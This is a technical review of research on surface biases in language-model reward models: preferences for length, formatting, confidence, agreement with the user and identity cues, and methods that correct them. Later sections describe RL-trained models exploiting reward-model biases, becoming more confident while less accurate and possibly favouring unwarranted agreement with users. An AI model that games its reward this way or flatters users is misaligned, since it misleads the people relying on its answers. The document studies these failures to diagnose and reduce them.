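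The results in the table fit this. These models also ranked all the paraphrases correctly in the experiment on agreement. After chat training, they lost 5.4 points in French and 4.2 in Spanish, about half as much as the explicit models lost. They were also slightly more accurate on both translations. After maths training, they were the only models to score above 50% on chat pairs, though not by much.

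The comparison is less clean than the one between explicit and implicit models because the loss also differed. It was $-\ln P(\text{Yes})$ for the chosen response plus $-\ln P(\text{No})$ for the rejected one. Each response has its own target, so this loss fixes the zero point of the reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. It also trains the model to answer "No" to a good response that lost to a better one.

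These models answered without reasoning. Many newer generative reward models first write an assessment of the response, which could help them notice less obvious errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that without reasoning, a scalar reward model tends to learn features that are easy to observe, such as style, politeness and detail. This claim is an argument and does not come from measuring the models' preferences.

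*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning improves accuracy when the data and the starting model are the same. The generative model writes an assessment of a response and then answers whether the response is good. Because a different assessment could lead to a different answer, the method samples four assessments of each response and averages the probabilities of "Yes". It trains the model on the Bradley-Terry loss, using the logarithm of this average as the reward. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and show the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

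| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar, with a ready-made assessment added to the response | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Generative | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| Generative, without the error factor | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

The error factor in the last row is the prediction error $\sigma(-g)$ from the ordinary gradient. Without it, the generative model was less accurate than the scalar one on all three tests. Feng and colleagues found the same with the more common approach, which rewards a generative model for each verdict that matches the human choice and weights every pair equally. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained this way to compare two responses scored 53.7% in maths, compared with 85.4% for the new method. So reasoning alone does not make a reward model more accurate.

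With the right loss, the gain over the scalar model was largest in maths, where one would expect reasoning to matter most. But Feng and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the generative models relied less on length, formatting or tone.

### Surface biases of generative and scalar models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured such preferences in 11 generative and 7 scalar models. They took pairs of responses labelled by people and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove a surface feature from the better response and add it to the worse one. They then counted how often a model switched to the worse response after ranking the original pair correctly. For gender and race, they instead put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better response. The table gives the percentage of initially correct judgements that switched,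 for seven of the models.

| Model | Type | Length | Formatting | Confidence | Agreement with the user | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative, prompted | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative, prompted | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Selene-1-Mini (Llama 3.1 8B) | Generative, fine-tuned | 23.9 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 30.0 | 17.4 | 19.5 |
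| Skywork V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 12.5 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 21.1 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar | 22.2 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | Scalar | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 32.5 | 39.3 |

Neither type is consistently less biased. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose language models resist surface features better than specialised judges, particularly if they reason before answering. But the general-purpose models that did best, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are also much larger than the scalar models. Qwen3-8B and the Skywork scalar model built on it are the closest match in size and origin. The Skywork model switched less often for every feature in the table, though the difference for formatting was negligible. This comparison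 is also imperfect, because the Skywork model had been trained for the task on a large preference collection, while Qwen3-8B was only prompted to do it.

The selection of test pairs may also favour generative models. After the edits, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which another generative model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human label. This removed pairs in which the edit changed which response was better, but also pairs in which the added feature misled Gemini. Models with similar weaknesses would then appear less biased than they are.

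Zhou and colleagues report that gender and race affect scalar models more than generative ones. Part of this difference could come from a penalty for any irrelevant opening sentence, since the identity statement is unrelated to the question and always appears in the better response. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the effect is due to identity.

A generative model that compares two responses in one prompt can also be biased by their order, which can't happen when each response is scored separately. When Zhou and colleagues moved the better response from first place to second, Qwen3-8B changed 45.8% of its correct judgements and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 9.6%.

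Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as the type of score. Both Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B are scalar, but the older one switched more than twice as often for formatting and more than three times as often for confidence. Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer series' robustness to a larger, better-curated set of preference data. Researchers could isolate the effect of the score type by running these tests on generative and scalar models that share a starting point and training pairs, such as those Feng and colleagues trained.

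## What happens when one cause is changed

If a reward model's preference is caused by its training data, its pretrained features or the way its score is computed, changing that part should change the preference. Methods for correcting reward models can therefore be used to test these causes, although most were designed to fix the models.

The inference is imperfect because a correction can hide a preference without changing what caused it. When all ten difference vectors are $(1,3)$, gradient descent gives length three times the weight of content. Setting the length weight to zero afterwards makes the head rank new pairs by content, but this edit would work equally well if the weight had come from the annotators' log-odds or from stopping training early. We can therefore use a correction made after training to locate a preference, but not to explain how it arose. Changing the data and retraining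 gives better evidence about origins, although the result still depends on the same pretrained network and optimiser.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues applied a method called patterning to reward models. It estimates how each training pair affects a set of benchmark losses, then works backwards to a new weight for each pair. They first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on 74,508 pairs from Skywork's preference collection. They then sampled slightly altered copies of the trained model, favouring copies that still fitted the training data well, and recorded each copy's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.

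Let $\phi_s$ be the loss on one of these three splits, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ the average training loss. The susceptibility of the split to the pair is

$$\chi_{sj} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_s,\; \ell_j - L),$$

with the covariance taken over the sampled copies. Suppose that copies that fit pair $j$ unusually well tend to do badly on the Hard comparisons. The susceptibility is then positive, and giving the pair more weight should raise the Hard loss.

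The next step inverts this relationship. Many sets of weights would produce the same small change $m$ in the three losses, and the pseudo-inverse $\chi^{+}$ picks the one that departs least from equal weights:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} m)_j.$$

Wang and colleagues chose $m = (2, -1, -2)$ to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, and they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. Retraining with the new weights gave the following accuracies, in percent and averaged over five runs. The last row comes from a more detailed target that treats five subject areas separately.

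| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, the score on Hard rose by as much as the score on Easy fell, and the score on Normal, where the styles match, dropped slightly. The model therefore relied less on style but did not get better at recognising correct answers. Training on this target should lower the Easy score, since a model that ignores style has no advantage there.

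The effect varied widely by subject. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so the model no longer preferred either style on average. In code, Easy accuracy stayed at 73% and Hard at 29%. The model barely beat chance on code when the styles matched, so it had little signal of correctness to use in place of style, but that doesn't explain why it still preferred elaborate style in code after the reweighting.

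These results support the data account, because the backbone and the training method stayed the same while the weight on style changed. The account is also supported by a cruder reweighting, in which Wang and colleagues set the weights from the difference in length alone. Hard accuracy became higher than Easy accuracy, but the RewardBench 2 score fell much more than before. Changing the balance of lengths in the data can therefore reverse the preference for style, but changing only that balance also discards information about quality.

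The large effect of reweighting suggests that training stopped far short of the max-margin solution in the margin account, since positive weights do not change that solution. The swapped labels weaken this argument somewhat, because they change the constraints that define the solution.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, so some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check because they consulted it when choosing the target and its strength. The method also relies on a linear approximation that is valid only for small changes, and these weights changed a lot (their standard deviation was 0.56 around an average close to 1).

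### A side effect traced to 2,112 pairs

The three-loss target reduced Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the RM-Bench prompts that only sound harmful, where the correct response is to help. The helpful answer there is usually much longer than the refusal, so Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs in which the preferred response was also much longer.

In 2,112 pairs, the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one had more than twice as many words. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. The reweighting therefore gave the model less evidence that a long, helpful answer can be better than a short refusal, and the swapped pairs trained it to prefer the refusal.

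To test this explanation, they set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. Easy accuracy on these prompts then fell by 13 points instead of 44, while the overall gain on Hard stayed at about 14 points. So fewer than 3% of the pairs caused about two-thirds of the drop. This is unusually direct evidence that a small class of comparisons can determine how a reward model treats one type of response. The fifteen-loss target avoided the drop almost entirely but lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

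### The same weights on other models

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other reward models. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. If the comparisons alone determined the preference for style, the same weights should work about equally well on any pretrained network.

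The effect of a training pair therefore seems to depend on the network that learns from it. This fits the formula for a new response's reward, in which each training pair contributes according to how its difference vector aligns with the response's representation. Within one model family, those alignments may be similar enough for the weights to carry over from one model to another.

It is still unclear whether Llama's preference for style responds less to any reweighting or would change more with different weights. Answering that would require estimating susceptibilities for Llama itself, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips for Gemma 2 9B.

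### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the vector that the reward head reads. For each bias they collected texts with and without the feature, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same problem. The normalised difference between the two average representations gives a direction $p$, and the correction removes whatever part of a representation lies along it:

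$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

With a linear head, this is the same as editing the head, because

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h.$$

The correction sets the head's weight along $p$ to zero, whether it was positive or negative. It can therefore fix a preference for long answers in one model and a penalty for them in another.

The table compares each reward model before and after the correction. The length columns show the win rate of verbose correct solutions minus that of concise correct ones, in percentage points. The hedging columns show the accuracy lost when only the correct answer hedges. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the model's preferred confidence statement and whether it identified the right answer.

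| Reward model | Length, before | Length, after | Hedging, before | Hedging, after | Confidence, before | Confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34.2 | 0.8 | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

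The correction almost eliminated the penalty for hedging and made the remaining preference for direct answers more sensible. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama almost always scored the direct form of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged form. Afterwards, it did so in 65% of the cases it ranked correctly and 34% of those it ranked wrongly. The representation must already have contained information about the model's reliability, but the head's large weight on hedging had masked it.

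Statements of confidence are harder to correct. Fully removing their directions doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. Removing only half of the component left Skywork-Llama at 0.35 and raised the AllenAI model to 0.33. The directions probably carry some useful information about correctness, which full removal discards along with the bias. Correcting preferences about answer order gave mixed results. On mathematics questions, the gap between the first and last positions fell from 37 to 9 points for DeBERTa, but only from 24 to 19 for Skywork-Llama.

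This method did not correct agreement with the user, since any reduction in agreement with false claims made something else worse, such as agreement with true ones. The models could answer these questions unaided, so removing a feature that tracked only agreement should have improved results on both true and false claims. The direction for agreement must therefore overlap with signals the model uses to recognise good answers. Fein and colleagues also judged that sensitivity to the style of particular language models was too entangled with content for a single direction to isolate.

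The data account would predict this overlap if users in the training prompts were often right, because agreement and correctness would then occur together. The overlap could equally come from pretraining. The successful corrections are also ambiguous. They show that the head put a large weight on a direction the backbone already provided, which is consistent with the log-odds, learning-order and margin accounts.

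A direction learned from one kind of text may not suit another. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, removing a length direction learned from mathematics solutions cut DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised Skywork-Llama's from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues computed new directions from similar prompts to correct the choice of the best of 64 answers to general instructions, and the average absolute correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing the directions for length, hedging and answer order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

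### Suppressing features in the early layers

SteerRM, the method of Sun and colleagues, acts much earlier in the network. It switches off the sparse-autoencoder features for formatting that reward models inherit from their language models. It also works outside the Llama family. In a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, it raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8% and lowered Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 83.3%.

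The same pattern holds for politeness. Adding small polite phrases to the rejected responses lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the corresponding features raised it to 66.0%.

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method without the autoencoder. They averaged the difference between the activations for Markdown and plain text in each layer, then subtracted that average while the model scored a response. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% for all six Llama-based models. For the Skywork model, Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, but Easy fell to 20.8% and Normal to 54.0%. The edit therefore reversed the model's preference for formatting and removed most of its ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

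They conclude that a correction has to separate the activations into sparse features first, because the raw difference mixes formatting with content. The test doesn't establish this, since it subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones with no formatting to remove. Fein and colleagues also used a raw average difference, but they projected it out at the last layer, which removes only as much of it as each response contains, and accuracy held up. Applying that projection to the formatting data would be a fairer comparison.

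### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction of the score itself subtracts a fixed amount for each character. A more flexible one, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical reward at each length from responses of similar length and subtracts the estimate. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with their own method, CIRM, which edits individual neurons. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent for two open reward models. GRM is based on Gemma 2 2B. (The baseline scores for FsfairX are a few points higher than those that RM-Bench's creators reported.)

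| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
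| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Regression brought GRM close to neutral but made FsfairX favour the plainer style. Omitted-variable bias would naturally produce this overshoot. If longer responses are better on average in the data used for the regression, the fitted curve includes the reward for their quality, and subtracting it penalises length even in pairs where the extra words add no quality. The overshoot does not show in the overall score because RM-Bench has as many Easy comparisons as Hard ones.

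Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) build the correction into training in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict the reward from the response's length alone. After that, they alternate between updating the second network's prediction and training the reward model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its rewards and that prediction. On a version of hh-rlhf, they measure accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which the rejected response is longer.

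| Base model and training | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The corrected models predict human choices about as well as the ordinary ones while relying much less on length. The comparison data therefore did little to determine how much weight the models put on length. Ordinary training produced a large weight, so the optimiser or the pretrained features must have contributed to it.

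One weakness of the penalty is that it uses correlations across a batch of different prompts, even though the zero point of the reward can differ between prompts. A model could lower the correlation by giving less reward to every response to prompts that call for long answers, without changing how it ranks responses to the same prompt. The large shifts in the table show that the rankings did change, but some of the training pressure may have gone into this harmless adjustment.

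In the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted, the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that suits short answers would therefore be too large for long ones. They acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, in which case removing the correlation between reward and length entirely would overcorrect.

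### Editing individual neurons

CIRM, the neuron-level method in the first table, finds neurons whose activity after the last token is strongly correlated with one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It replaces each of these neurons' activations with that neuron's median value while the model scores a response. It edits 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's.

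Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off in accuracy between pairs in which a surface feature helps and pairs in which it hurts. But CIRM changes very little. Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. When the two models chose between responses to create training data, the share of pairs in which they preferred the longer response fell from 54.9% to 51.7% for GRM and stayed at 63% for FsfairX. Language models trained on the corrected labels won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo in most cases. Reduced bias probably doesn't explain the improvement with FsfairX, because its labels were about as biased as before.

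The effect may be small because a neuron's activity can correlate closely with length without affecting the reward. Many neurons may also carry the same information, so the rest can make up for the edited ones. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, as were SteerRM's formatting features, which suggests that these features come from pretraining.

### When a correction strengthens another bias

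A correction can remove one preference from the reward and still leave the trained language model no better. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their framework, a correction of feature $i$ reduces the reward's reliance $g_i$ on it, as measured on some test set. In the simplest case, the correction subtracts the linear part:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

On that test set, reliance on feature $i$ is now zero and reliance on every other feature is unchanged. But reinforcement learning produces responses with a different mixture of features.

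A case with two features shows how another bias can grow. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed in the original language model's responses, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the reward is linear in them with weights $g$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, as in the derivation of DPO, ideal training shifts the average features by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, g.$$

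Removing the weight $g_1$ on length therefore changes the average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}\,g_1/\beta$. For example, if both features have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because shorter answers hedge less, and $\beta$ and both weights are 1, training raises length and confidence by 0.5 each. Without the weight on length, training lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1. Confidence rises more, even though its own weight is unchanged, because the reward no longer favors longer answers, which hedge more.

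Substitution in this example requires the two features to be negatively correlated in the language model's own responses. If longer answers also contain more lists, removing the reward for length reduces both. Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, even an improvement, as a redirection of optimisation pressure, so it is broader than the name suggests.

The paper's main theorem shows that no score computed from the test data alone can distinguish four different outcomes of training. The proof constructs four starting language models for which the reward, the correction, the true quality of every response and the test data are identical. With the first model, training improves quality and no other bias changes. With the second, quality improves but another bias changes. With the third, another bias changes and quality doesn't improve. With the fourth,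 quality falls and no other bias changes. The construction depends on the test responses coming from a different distribution than the language model's own, as they do in most reward-model benchmarks. The theorem proves that substitution can go unnoticed, but not that it is common.

According to a second theorem, researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other unwanted features in responses generated after training with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. The hard part in practice is choosing which features to track and measuring quality reliably.

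In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against the Skywork-Llama reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to correctness, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. Multiple-choice accuracy and agreement with the user did not change noticeably.

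It is less certain that a shift towards confidence caused most of the harm. The rise of 0.04 is small next to the 15-point loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may leave out useful reasoning. The length penalty was also severe. In one model of the same Skywork series, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 was only 3.65, so the penalty for 100 extra tokens could be twice as large as a typical difference in quality. The Skywork-Llama model already penalised verbose mathematics solutions, so this test added a bias against length more than it removed a bias towards it.

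A retest of the length regression gives clearer evidence that a standard check, the correlation between reward and length pooled across all prompts, can mislead. Across five reward models, the regression reduced the average absolute value of this correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the correlation ended up negative for the four newer models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the regression. On grade-school mathematics, using the corrected reward to pick the best answer lowered one model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

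Correcting one preference could also affect another. Shinoda and colleagues found that language models trained on GRM's labels used more exclamation marks after either length correction, rising from 0.50 per answer to 0.66 with the penalty and 0.62 with the regression. The same corrections did not increase them when FsfairX supplied the labels. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favour unwarranted agreement, although their reinforcement-learning experiment found no increase in such agreement.

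These experiments concern the training of the language model, so they don't explain how the reward model acquired its weights. But something similar could happen in reward-model training. If rebalanced data makes length useless for predicting choices, length no longer reduces the gradient for the other features, so correctness, confidence and agreement can all gain weight faster. Measuring these feature weights with double rewrites before and after retraining would show which of them replaces length.
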